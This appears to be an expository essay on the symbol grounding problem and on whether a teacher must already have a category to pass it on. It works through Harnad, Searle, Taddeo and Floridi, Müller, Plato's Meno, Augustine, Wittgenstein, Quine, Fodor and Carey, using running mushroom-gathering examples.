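# The symbol grounding problem and whether a teacher can supply concepts it lacks

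## The problem of giving symbols meaning

The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to an outside interpreter. It grew out of a debate in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind over whether thinking is a form of computation. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the name and gave the problem its best-known statement in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). Harnad (1993) put it more briefly in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*: computation manipulates meaningless symbols that somebody can interpret, whereas the meanings of a person's thoughts do not depend on anybody's interpretation.

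A woman who gathers mushrooms to eat uses the words "edible" and "poisonous", and she can also tell which mushrooms to pick and which to leave. A printed field guide has no such ability, and the word "poisonous" in it means something because a reader can take the book into the woods and look. The problem is what a machine would need for the word to mean something to the machine itself, without a human reader. One natural answer is a teacher who shows it many mushrooms and names each one, but this raises the question of what the teacher must already have for the lesson to work.

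### Symbols that run on shape alone

In the symbol grounding problem, a symbol is a token whose shape is arbitrary with respect to what it stands for. Harnad lists eight criteria for a formal symbol system, and the argument depends on two of them. One is that the system manipulates tokens by rules that apply only to their shapes. The other is that the system can be interpreted systematically, which means that someone can read the tokens as standing for objects and the strings of tokens as describing states of affairs, consistently throughout the system.

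Suppose a program for mushroom gatherers contains the rule that white gills, a ring on the stem and a cup at the base together yield the output POISONOUS. If POISONOUS were replaced everywhere with K17, the program would compute exactly what it did before, but its users would no longer understand the output. This is a problem for theories of the mind, not for useful software. Harnad remarks in a note that nobody needs an automated dictionary to mean anything by its entries. But Jerry Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn and other defenders of the symbolic view held that human thoughts are symbol strings of this kind, and human thoughts mean something to the people who have them.

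The most famous attack on that view is the Chinese room, from Searle's (1980) *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle had in mind the programs of Roger Schank's group at Yale, which could answer questions about short stories. Told that a man stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, such a program would report that he had not eaten it. Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the characters by shape. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules to pass characters back. Unknown to him, the papers contain a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still has no idea what any character means. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so running the rules cannot be enough for knowing what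 the symbols mean.

Twenty-seven researchers published comments alongside the article, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and the dispute has never been settled. Some critics answered that the whole room, including the rules and paper, knows Chinese even if the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man as further characters, which Müller sums up as "just more Chinese" in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025).

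Harnad accepts Searle's argument against the computer but disagrees with him about the robot. A man with a rule book can take the computer's place because a program does not depend on what runs it, whereas seeing and grasping do depend on the device. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, points out that Searle could not turn himself into the robot by following instructions, because part of what the robot does is not instruction-following. Searle's reply requires a camera that delivers finished symbols to a program that manipulates them, but nobody has to build a robot that way. Harnad seems to have the stronger argument here. Harnad (1993), in *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets*, therefore looks for what is missing in sensors and in neural networks that turn their signals into categories. What is missing is called grounding, a connection between a symbol and what it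 stands for that does not depend on an outside interpreter.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from this book alone. She looks up a character, finds a string of other characters, looks those up and finds more. Harnad calls the task difficult, but people who decipher ancient scripts manage something very similar by drawing all the meaning in their solution from what they already knew. They already speak a language, can guess what an ancient people was likely to write about, and can count how often each sign appears.

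Harnad thinks that a learner with no first language and no experience of the world could not learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every entry would lead her only to more Chinese symbols. He thinks that even the entire body of Chinese literature would not help. The real problem is that a mind made of nothing but symbols would be in the same position. Unlike a decipherer, who can work out meanings from what she already knows, it would have no prior knowledge to use.

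In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) measured the circularity of dictionary definitions. They treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. Given a set of words that a reader already knows, another word is definable if its definition uses only words that are in the set or have already been defined from it. The set is a grounding set if every other word in the dictionary is definable in this way.

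Suppose a dictionary defines "edible" as "not poisonous" and "poisonous" as "not edible". A reader who knows neither word can't learn either from the dictionary, but one who has learned one of them elsewhere can work out the other from its definition. More generally, a set of known words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions like this one.

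Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that the smallest grounding sets hold only about 1% of a dictionary's words, which means hundreds of words for the two learners' dictionaries in their sample. Each dictionary has a huge number of these minimal sets, so no single list of words is the foundation of the language. The team simplified heavily to get the 1% figure, keeping only the first sense of each word and ignoring grammar and word order. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, have since tried to separate the senses of words by translating definitions into graphs of their meaning. A better method may change this figure but cannot reduce it to zero, because a finite dictionary that defines every word it uses must contain circular definitions, and the reader needs something other than a definition to break the circle.

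### From a horse to the word "horse"

Harnad's proposal begins with discrimination, the ability to judge whether two things are the same or different, and how different. This ability requires no words. Someone who looks at two horses can tell them apart without any idea of what a horse is. Harnad explains this by iconic representations, internal analog copies of the pattern that an object casts on the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. To compare two horses, the system in effect lays one copy over the other and registers the mismatch, which doesn't require an interpreter in the head to look at the copies. The same ability lets a novice in the woods say that one mushroom cap is browner than another.

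Identifying a horse is harder. It means giving every horse the same response, usually an arbitrary one such as the name "horse", and not giving it to mules, donkeys, giraffes or stones. The copies alone are not enough for this, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, with no clear boundary between horses and mules. Identification needs a filter that discards most of the copy and keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things that could be mistaken for them. Harnad calls the filter's output a categorical representation. Some of these representations may be innate, but evolution could hardly have supplied every category a person would need, so he concludes that people learn most of them.

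A category is a class of things that an agent can reliably tell from other things, and having the category means having that ability. Harnad (2005), in *To Cognize is to Categorize*, holds that categories consist in behaving differently toward different kinds of things. His first example is what we do or don't eat.

At this stage the learner can name things but can do little else with the names. She reliably says "horse" when a horse is there, and Harnad describes a stock of such names as an inert taxonomy. The remaining step is to combine the names into propositions about category membership, using a few logical words such as "and" and "not". These propositions are symbolic representations, and they get their grounding from the names they contain. For example, someone who has never seen a zebra can learn that it is a horse with stripes. Once a category is linked to others in this way, it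 is a concept, which the learner can use for reasoning as well as sorting. She can then use "poisonous" to decide what not to pick, and also connect it with illness and with danger to small children and pets.

In the resulting hybrid system, rules still combine symbols according to their shapes, but the basic names also depend on features of the things they name. If POISONOUS were renamed K17, K17 would still pick out the poisonous mushrooms. Harnad would test whether such a system meets the formal criteria and can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admits that passing does not guarantee meaning as a person experiences it.

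### Feedback, and who gives it

Harnad acknowledges a gap in his scheme. The whole scheme depends on the filter, and he has said what the filter must do but not how a system acquires one or finds the features.

Some thinkers doubted that the members of a category share any such features. They argued that if you look for what all horses, or all games, have in common, you find nothing. Edible mushrooms seem to support them, since they have no single look in common. Harnad replies that nobody had yet searched properly, and that introspection is the wrong way to search. People do sort things successfully by their senses, so the sensory signal must contain something that lets them. A learner also needs only the features that separate edible mushrooms from the ones she might mistake for them. Harnad's essay *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* observes that these features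 vary from place to place. A gatherer near Tbilisi has different lookalikes to worry about from a gatherer near Atlanta.

Harnad proposes using a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, to find the features. It would receive icons "paired with feedback indicating their names". The network names an icon, the feedback supplies the correct name, and the network adjusts its connections so that features that reliably go with that name count for more. Over many examples, it learns to distinguish icons that are easily confused. The outcome is always provisional. Harnad takes an extreme case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, that people might have first applied the word "gold" only to fool's gold, and thinks they could still have learned to identify real gold.

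For this purpose, the network needs feedback and cannot just group similar things together. Harnad (1996) wrote in *Re: Categorisation and Prototypes* that a learner who is given the right answers must group the right mushrooms together, and that raw similarity may mislead her. The deadly death cap looks much more like the edible paddy straw mushroom than the paddy straw mushroom looks like a chanterelle, which is also edible.

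Feedback has to come from either the world or a teacher. Getting sick after eating a mushroom can correct a mistake, although *Uncomplemented Categories* notes that this sort of feedback may cut the learning short. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad simulated foragers that learned either by such trial and error or by hearsay. A teacher is any agent whose labels, descriptions, questions or rewards guide a learner, and a label is the name or verdict that the teacher attaches to an example. If a teacher can attach the right labels only because it already has the category, the problem has only moved from the network to the teacher.

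How much that matters depends on what a teacher can lack and still teach. "The teacher doesn't know" can mean that the teacher lacks accurate labels, the category itself, a description of the category, or understanding. These meanings are easy to confuse.

A gatherer who labels a basket of mushrooms in a hurry at dusk might get one in ten wrong. Her labels are less accurate, but she can still tell the mushrooms apart, and in daylight she would sort the same basket correctly.

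A clerk with no interest in mushrooms compares photographs of what people cooked with records of who fell ill, and labels each picture "edible" or "poisonous". His labels may well be better than hers, but he lacks the category, so he can only guess whether a fresh mushroom is edible. He has a test of a sort, but it works only on mushrooms that somebody has already eaten.

The gatherer's grandmother has sorted mushrooms for sixty years without a mistake, but she cannot state the features she goes by, except to say that the bad ones look wrong. If Harnad is right about the filter, people like her should be common, since a network can settle its weights without producing a sentence about them. The opposite also happens, when someone can recite the field guide's paragraph on the death cap but fails to recognize one.

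Understanding is a grasp of why something is so, which a person shows by explaining it and by handling new cases. It asks for more than Searle meant by the word, which was only knowing what the sentences of a story are about. A market inspector may sort every crate correctly and name the features that he relies on, the white gills and the ring and the cup at the base, with no idea why the mushroom that has them destroys the liver. Ask him whether boiling would make it safe and he has nothing to go on. (It would not.)

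## The argument that a teacher must already have the category

A gatherer may have learned to recognize poisonous mushrooms because her grandmother labelled them for her, and the grandmother may have learned from her own mother in the same way. Somebody further back must have had the category without learning it from a person who already had it. This is the regress argument, and with its premises written out it runs as follows:

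1. To learn a category from a teacher, a learner needs labels that are right, or mostly right.
2. A teacher can give the right labels only if it already has the category.
3. The teacher either learned the category from an earlier teacher, who must then have had it too, or came to have it in some other way.
4. A chain of teachers cannot go back forever.
5. Therefore someone came to have the category in some other way, and teaching cannot explain where it came from.

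People who use the argument against machines usually conclude that any meaning a machine's symbols seem to have still belongs to the teacher it learned from. This stronger conclusion needs another premise, that a learner continues to depend on whoever helped it learn.

### Meaning that comes from somebody else

The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater wrote in 1992 that any content people ascribe to a neural network is "parasitic on the meanings in the head of the observer". In *Symbol Grounding* (1993), they gave as a reason that the programmer has usually prepared the network's input, so anyone can change what the network seems to be about by interpreting that input differently.

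Suppose a network receives three digits for each mushroom, one each for white gills, a ring and a cup, and learns to output 1 for the poisonous ones. A used-car dealer could read the same digits as rust, high mileage and a cracked windscreen, and the output as a warning not to buy, without changing anything inside the network. When Christiansen and Chater wrote, few networks learned from raw sensory data, and they report that those attempts usually failed. Networks now routinely learn from photographs, which are harder to reinterpret as something else, but people still choose the photographs and often label them.

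The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi (2005) turned this sort of complaint into a general test, which they call the zero semantic commitment condition. A solution has to explain how an artificial agent comes to have meanings without presupposing any. Nobody may build meanings into the agent beforehand (innatism), and nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside (externalism). *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* reviewed eight solutions proposed in the fifteen years after Harnad's article and concluded that all eight fail the test. The agent may have its own sensors, motors and learning algorithms, as long as these are not already semantic. The list of permitted resources even includes "educational" ones, which is surprising given what Taddeo and Floridi later say about teachers.

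Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to Harnad's hybrid system by imagining a robot called PERC, which has a digital video camera and neural networks but starts with no meanings. PERC is supposed to acquire categories such as "quadruped animal" by going through Harnad's stages. Taddeo and Floridi argue that if its networks learn with supervision, these categories come from whoever selects the training examples in advance and repeatedly corrects the networks.

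PERC's networks might instead learn without supervision, finding structure in the input with no correct answers to learn from. Units in the same layer compete to respond to each input, and different units come to respond to different kinds of thing. Taddeo and Floridi say that this doesn't help, because the networks still need built-in biases and feature detectors that a supervisor has programmed, and somebody has to check afterwards whether the groups the networks found make sense.

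The point about checking is weak. A person may have to look at PERC's groups to find out whether they are sensible, but PERC has already sorted the animals by then. The point about biases is stronger. There are endless ways to divide up what a camera records, so a network that groups horses together, rather than brown things on the left of the picture, must have had some tendency to do so from the start.

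Taddeo and Floridi argue that even if PERC let one stored horse stand for all horses, it would still need to have grouped the horses as a class and chosen one as the model. If the chosen horse is white, something would also have to determine that it stands for horses and not for white things. Letting one example stand for a whole class resembles what George Berkeley proposed in the eighteenth century, against John Locke's theory that the mind forms general ideas by abstraction.

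Taddeo and Floridi make the same objection to systems that people have built. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad simulated a network with an artificial retina of forty-nine units that learned to name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. Taddeo and Floridi object that the trainer already knew which shape was which. In a simulation by Billard and Dautenhahn, eight agents learned words for coloured patches and their locations by imitating a ninth, which had the whole vocabulary from the start. Taddeo and Floridi say that the hard question is how the ninth agent got its language, and that this question is the symbol grounding problem itself.

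Kismet, a robotic head built at MIT, could learn words from a human trainer. To teach it "green", the trainer shows it a green object while saying the word, then hides the object and brings it back only if the robot looks for it and makes a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi say this is not very different from uploading a lookup table, because the trainer has already connected the word with the colour. They also argue that Kismet would use "green" as a proper name for that one object, as people call a black dog Blackie, and wouldn't apply it to other green things. If they are right about that, Kismet never acquired the category. But the fault would then be in how Kismet learns, and a trainer who had discovered green for herself wouldn't fix it.

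The AI researcher Luc Steels makes a similar complaint about his own field. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he describes Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could carry out commands such as going to the next room and approaching the big pyramid in the corner. To do this, Shakey had to perceive the room, parse the sentence, and make and carry out a plan. But its designers had worked out what would count as "big" and as a "pyramid", and had programmed the links between words and things by hand. Steels concludes that the semantics "came from us, humans".

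By the late 1970s, AI researchers had largely given up on programming such links by hand and had turned to machine learning, mainly supervised learning from examples and counterexamples. Steels thinks that this works, and cites a robot that Deb Roy and his collaborators taught with example sentences and situations. He still thinks that it will never solve the grounding problem. A human arranges the robot's world, selects the examples, and takes the words and the concepts behind them from an existing human language, so the semantics still come from people. (Steels believes that robots that build up a language among themselves have since solved the problem.)

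The same argument now appears in work on language models. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that any grounding available to them is "human-delivered". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière frame Harnad's question as one about acquiring meaning rather than merely inheriting it, but inherited meaning can still belong to the system that inherits it.

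### Where categories come from, and who can teach them

The regress argument shows that not everyone who has a category can have got it from a teacher who already had it, because someone must first have acquired it another way. This would refute the view that teaching explains all categories, but Harnad doesn't hold that view. His mushroom eaters can learn by getting sick, and he leaves room for inborn equipment. In his 1993 reply to Christiansen and Chater, he suggests that people may be born with most of what they need to detect stripes, although detecting horses takes real learning.

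The argument conflates two questions. The origin question is how any agent came to have a category. The transfer question is whether a teacher must have a category for its learner to acquire it. The regress argument rules out one answer to the origin question, an endless chain of earlier teachers who had the category. It doesn't help answer the transfer question, because it assumes without support that a teacher needs the category to give the right labels.

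That assumption looks doubtful in the case of the clerk who labels the mushroom photographs using the records of who fell ill. His labels are good although he lacks the category. He is only passing on what the diners found out, but they lacked the category too, or they would not have eaten the mushrooms.

Taddeo and Floridi ask the origin question, which is how an agent could ground its symbols by itself. They acknowledge that the proposals they reject may work perfectly well in actual robots, and they do not deny that an engineer could build an agent whose symbols are grounded somehow. So a person who only wants to know whether a robot can learn "poisonous" from a trainer can accept everything they say about origins and still pursue that question.

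They also treat children differently from robots. In discussing Kismet, they say that with a human learner it is correct to assume an inborn readiness for language, an existing language, and a community of speakers who can pass it on. A girl who learns "green" from her mother therefore gets both kinds of help that the condition forbids. If "green" still means something to her, then such help cannot be what stops the word from meaning something to a robot. The robot may lack something else that the girl has, but showing this would require saying what it is.

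### After the teacher has gone

The stronger conclusion, that a taught learner's meanings still belong to its teacher, follows only if the learner remains dependent on its teacher. Harnad's reply is the best place to test whether it remains dependent.

Harnad agrees with much of Christiansen and Chater's criticism. When a programmer feeds a network descriptions of mushrooms, the network only relates one set of uninterpreted symbols to another. But he thinks they misdescribe the problem as symbols having too many possible interpretations. Even if POISONOUS provably had only one interpretation, a person would still be interpreting the symbol from outside.

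He has a regress argument of his own. If symbols had meaning only because somebody interpreted them, the interpreter's thoughts would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. Some meanings must therefore rest on something other than interpretation. This argument concerns what a symbol's meaning depends on now, so it is compatible with any amount of past teaching.

Harnad imagines a robot whose sensors receive light and sound directly from real objects, rather than through a programmer's descriptions. It could do everything with those objects that people can do, and talk about them as people do, a standard he calls the Total Turing Test. It would still pick out cats "whether or not anyone else interprets CAT as cat".

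The same test works for mushrooms. If every reader of a field guide died, the word "poisonous" in it would be a pattern of ink. But a gatherer who learned from a grandmother which mushrooms are poisonous can still avoid them after the grandmother dies, because the ability doesn't need its cause to persist. Steels concedes something close to this about machines, since he says that systems trained by supervised learning acquire their own methods for deciding where a symbol applies. In his account, people still supply the examples and choose the categories, but parents do the same for their children.

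Some categories do leave the learner dependent on other people. Steels gives holy water as an example of something that no perceptual process could ground. A learner can sort it from tap water only by relying on people who know what happened to it. Cats and poisonous things, by contrast, have features of their own that a learner can detect.

Taddeo and Floridi are not satisfied with Harnad's reply. They argue that either the reply succeeds and makes his proposal too general to be of much interest, or the proposal is a substantial claim about meaning and the original objection applies in full. They dismiss the first possibility too quickly, because a robot that could find cats by itself and talk about them as people do would be of considerable interest, whatever else was true of it.

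Harnad also distinguishes grounding from meaning. He grants that a robot that passed the Total Turing Test might still mean nothing by its words, and that an ungrounded system might mean something. He is only betting that the robot would have a mind. His reply therefore shows that a taught robot's sorting can be its own, but it doesn't show that the robot's meanings are its own.

### What counts as a mistake

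The other side has a better argument, which starts from mistakes. Suppose someone walking home at night mistakes a pattern of shadows for a person. If her internal state is about whatever regularly causes it, and shadows regularly cause it at night, then the state is about people or shadows, and she made no mistake. Christiansen and Chater use this example to argue that a correlation between a state and things in the world cannot be enough to determine what the state is about.

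They consider a remedy from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who proposed in 1981 that the learning period fixes what the state is about. During the lesson, the state occurs only with people, so it is about people. If it later occurs with shadows, that counts as a mistake.

If this is right, a teacher's influence outlasts the lesson. Imagine two gatherers who have both learned to put mushrooms with white gills, a ring and a cup into a separate basket. One learned from her grandmother, who was teaching her which mushrooms are poisonous, and the other from an illustrator, who wanted mushrooms with those features to draw. Neither knows anything else about mushrooms, and they sort in the same way. Each then finds a harmless mushroom that has all three features and puts it in the separate basket. Only the grandmother's pupil seems to have made a mistake. How they sort doesn't explain the difference,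 which seems to come from what their teachers were teaching.

Christiansen and Chater do not think that a learning period can settle which category a learner acquires. A lesson contains a limited number of examples, and many categories fit them. Even with perfect feedback on which things are people, the examples might fit "person", "person or pattern of shadows" and "person not in camouflage" equally well. Which of these the learner has picked up depends on how she would respond to things that were not in the lesson, so if she responds to shadows as she does to people, she never learned "person".

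Which cases are clear depends on the category in question, so it doesn't help to say that only clear cases count, such as people seen in daylight. If the category is "people or shadows", night is an excellent time to detect its members.

This objection is also a problem for the idea that a taught learner merely borrows its teacher's category. If the examples don't settle which category the learner ends up with, the result depends partly on how the learner generalizes. Someone could reply that the teacher's purpose sets the standard along with her examples, and the case of the two gatherers gives that reply some support. But then the teacher's intention would make the difference, and a network receives only the labels.

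Harnad explains mistakes more simply. A gatherer is wrong when she eats the wrong mushroom, or when she goes hungry while a friend eats the one she refused. He thinks psychology isn't concerned with what mushrooms really are. On this view, the grandmother's pupil has made a mistake because she has missed a meal, and it would be a mistake even if she had taught herself.

Some categories have no consequences of this kind. Calling a turquoise scarf green makes nobody ill, and whether the word is correct depends mostly on how other speakers use it. A learner of "green" is still answerable to other people, as was the mother who taught her the word. Training history may therefore help to decide what counts as a mistake. But depending on other people for that standard is different from needing the teacher in order to sort, and it applies to people as much as to robots.

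### A condition that nobody could meet

Müller's *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* argues that no agent could satisfy the zero semantic commitment condition. A symbol has a meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it. Right and wrong require something that counts as success, and an agent without goals isn't trying to do anything, so nothing it does can succeed or fail. But an agent must have its goals from the start or get them from outside, and Taddeo and Floridi appear to forbid both.

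Appealing to evolution leads back to innatism. Müller imagines animals that come to use signals for things that matter to them, such as food and shelter. This could hardly happen within one lifetime. It would take a species many generations, and each new animal would then be born with part of what it needed.

He uses the argument against Taddeo and Floridi's own solution, in which a robot's symbols name the internal states that its actions produce. He argues that a robot with goals breaks their condition, while one without goals is like a sunflower turning toward the light, and its symbols mean nothing.

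Müller (2009) posed a related dilemma earlier, in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, for anyone who thinks the mind is a digital computer. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, it had meanings before it began computing. If it computes over meaningless symbols, it has no thoughts about anything yet, so it has nothing with which to start connecting symbols to the world. He concludes that some meaning has to be innate in both cases.

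Müller would rather researchers work on what he calls the easy problem, which is to explain what meaning enables an agent to do and to reproduce that ability in machines. He separates this from the hard problem of how physics gives rise to meaning, which he thinks is closely connected to consciousness and may not be a well-formed question.

Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition strictly, as their treatment of a robot they call ROS shows. ROS measures its distance from an object at regular intervals and plots the distances against time, so chasing something and escaping from it produce curves of different shapes. It groups its own actions by these shapes and uses the groups to predict what will happen next. No trainer labels anything, but Taddeo and Floridi still reject ROS because the programmer supplied the coordinate system and the plotting rules. Yet they allow an agent to have a camera,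 and it is hard to see why a way of plotting distances should count as a meaning if a camera does not.

A defender of the condition can answer Müller, partly with a point published before his critique. Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, say that goal-directed behaviour, such as a sunflower's, may evolve out of biochemical mechanisms that involve no meaning. Müller himself says that plants and protozoa have goals without meanings. The condition forbids only resources that are already semantic, so an agent could begin with goals and acquire meanings later.

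To explain where the goals come from, Taddeo and Floridi describe a simulated population in which the energy available in each part of the environment determines which agents do well. No programmer ranks the agents, but critics may reply that somebody still had to decide where to put the energy.

This answer probably defeats the objection that nobody could meet the condition, but it weakens the case against PERC. If a built-in tendency to turn toward light is not a meaning, then a built-in tendency to group pictures by outline rather than colour may not be one either. Even a trainer's label might be acceptable, since the network receives only a token and a correction, and would learn just as well if the token were K17. To object to PERC's biases while accepting the sunflower's, Taddeo and Floridi would need to explain what makes one built-in bias semantic and another merely mechanical.

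## What a learner must bring to a lesson

A grandmother points at a yellow mushroom and says "chanterelle". Her granddaughter could think the word means a colour, anything good to eat, mushrooms in general or this one mushroom. More examples would rule out some of these meanings but, as Christiansen and Chater pointed out, never all the wrong ones. If the girl ends up with the right category, she must have brought something to the lesson herself.

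How much a learner brings to a lesson affects how much the teacher has to supply. Some philosophers have concluded that learners bring nearly everything. If they are right, teachers never hand over categories, and the regress argument is wrong to assume that they do.

### The boy who doubled a square

In Plato's *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates asks a young aristocrat named Meno what virtue is. Meno's definitions fail, and Socrates, who says he doesn't know either, proposes they look for the answer together. Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, in which people who know a thing have no need to look for it and people who don't know it can't tell what to look for.

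Socrates answers that the soul is immortal and has the knowledge already, so what we call learning is recollection. To show this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that square has an area of sixteen. He tries three feet and gets nine, then admits that he doesn't know.

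Socrates now puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each original square has an area of four, and its diagonal cuts it in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight. The boy agrees that the line they wanted is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions.

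This is hard to accept because the questions are leading and Socrates draws the diagonals himself. Elsewhere he compares himself to a midwife past childbearing because he has no wisdom of his own, but here he plainly knows the answer.

Still, the boy does the checking. He works out the areas to reject his own wrong answers and accept the right one. This is enough to escape Meno's dilemma, because people often know enough about a thing to recognize it before they find it. The boy does not know which line he is looking for, but he can describe it as the side of a square with an area of eight, and he can test a candidate.

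In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy until the boy works out how to double the area of a square. The boy could do this only because he already spoke Greek, which Socrates checks beforehand, knew what a square was, and could count and multiply. Plato's theory of recollection is supposed to explain where such knowledge comes from. But if the soul learned it in an earlier life, Meno could ask how it recognized the answers then, and if the soul always had it, nobody ever learned it. The demonstration shows that a learner needs some way to recognize an answer but doesn't need to have the answer already.

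### What a pointing finger leaves open

Augustine's *De Magistro* (*The Teacher*), a dialogue with his son Adeodatus from about 389, argues that signs by themselves teach nothing. One of his examples is the rare word *sarabarae* in the Latin Bible, where three men come out of a furnace with their *sarabarae* unharmed. A reader who doesn't know what *sarabarae* are can't find out from the word. Explaining that they are head coverings helps only a reader who has already learned what heads and coverings are by seeing them. Augustine concludes that a sign can't teach a reader who doesn't know the thing it stands for, and that a reader who does know it has nothing to learn from the sign.

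Showing can also mislead a pupil. If a teacher who is already walking speeds up to show what "walking" means, the pupil may think it means hurrying. If the teacher is sitting, then stands up and takes ten steps, the pupil may think it means going exactly that far. Augustine still thinks showing can work. A man who has never seen a birdcatcher could watch one at work with his rods and birdlime and, if he was intelligent enough, understand the whole craft. Augustine credits this to Christ, an inner teacher whom every pupil consults, and holds that human teachers only prompt their pupils to look.

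Augustine is right that a word alone can't give anyone a category, but he overlooks a case in the second half of his dilemma. The granddaughter may have seen dozens of chanterelles without grouping them. Hearing the same word for each gives her a reason to look for what they share, so the word can help her form a category she didn't have.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) opens with a passage from the *Confessions* in which Augustine recalls learning to speak by watching his elders name things and move towards them. Suppose a teacher tries to define "two" by pointing at two nuts. The pupil may think "two" is a name for this particular group of nuts. The teacher could say "this number is two", but then the pupil has to know what a number is. Similarly, pointing at a chess piece and saying "this is the king" explains how to use the piece only to someone who already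 knows the game, or at least knows what it is to play a game.

Wittgenstein concludes that pointing works once the learner knows what sort of word to expect. He complains that Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country already speaking another language. Wittgenstein instead starts with training. In his example, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant learns to bring one. This explains how a word gets its use without a prior definition, but training covers only a limited number of slabs, and the assistant must apply the word to new ones as the builder expects. Here Wittgenstein relies on people's shared natural reactions, which the learner also brings to the lesson.

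In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and finds that people agree to "Gavagai?" whenever a rabbit is in view. But they would also agree if the word meant "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first he would have to translate "same", which raises the same problem.

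Quine went further and held that there is no fact about which translation is right. His rabbit example shows only that people can agree about when to use a word while its meaning stays open. This matters more for concepts than for categories. A person who can tell when rabbits are present can also tell when undetached rabbit parts are, so that ability doesn't distinguish the two concepts. The difference affects reasoning, for instance when someone has to say how many there are, because one rabbit has many parts.

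None of these arguments shows that real learners consider all the strange alternatives. Linguists do write down "rabbit", and children do learn "chanterelle". But their choice of these meanings remains unexplained, since the evidence fits so many others.

### Fodor's case against learning concepts

Fodor, one of the defenders of the symbolic view that Harnad was arguing against, took Augustine's side. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that the child really does arrive with a language, an inner one in which it thinks, and that it learns English by working out which inner terms the English words match. From this he drew a startling conclusion about concepts. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

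1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can state hypotheses only in concepts that she already has, so the only new concepts she can learn are logical combinations of old ones.
3. The concepts behind most simple words, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.
4. Therefore nobody can learn such a concept, because stating the right hypothesis would require having it already.

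Suppose a girl is trying to work out what "chanterelle" means. She guesses "yellow mushroom", and her grandmother corrects her by pointing out a yellow mushroom that isn't a chanterelle. She then tries "yellow mushroom with ridges underneath", and so on. If some combination of features defines a chanterelle, she can reach it this way. But attempts to define ordinary words have mostly failed, and if "chanterelle" has no definition, the only hypothesis that is exactly right is "chanterelles are chanterelles", which she can't consider unless she already has the concept.

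Fodor accepted that nearly all such concepts must then be innate, a view that both critics and supporters call Mad Dog Nativism. Carey puts the number of simple words in the *Oxford English Dictionary* at more than 500,000. Japola-DesVergnes (2013) reports that by 2008 Fodor had extended the argument to complex concepts, which would mean that nobody can learn any concept.

On this view, experience triggers concepts. A gosling that hatches in front of a man in boots may follow the boots as it would its mother, and the boots only have to be there and move. If concepts work like this, the grandmother's pointing triggers a concept the girl already had, and the grandmother need not have the concept herself. The clerk who labels photographs from medical records would do as well. On Fodor's view, teachers don't pass on categories, so the regress argument's assumption that a teacher must have a category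 in order to pass it on doesn't apply.

If concepts are innate, people would have had concepts such as "carburetor" before anyone built an engine, which is a very strange answer to the question of where concepts come from. Fodor himself later noticed another difficulty, that people tend to get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs. Hypothesis testing would easily explain this, because doorknobs are the relevant evidence. But if experience only triggers an innate concept, the trigger could be anything, and it would be an odd coincidence if each concept's trigger happened to be the thing the concept is about.

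### Learning without hypotheses

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, accepts the third step of Fodor's argument and rejects the first two. She points out that animals learn many things without choosing among hypotheses.

Her main example is the indigo bunting, a songbird that steers by the stars when it migrates. To do this, it has to know which part of the night sky is north. This knowledge is unlikely to be innate, because the earth's axis shifts and different stars mark north in different ages (Polaris does now, and Vega will one day). Instead, a nestling watches the sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. Nestlings raised in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point steered by that point when it was time to migrate. A bird that never sees the night sky as a nestling can't learn north later.

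The bunting learns "north" from the sky's rotation, without a teacher. It doesn't consider several candidates and reject all but one, or build "north" out of simpler ideas. Carey grants that what it acquires is probably closer to perception than to thought, so Fodor could reply that this is not a concept.

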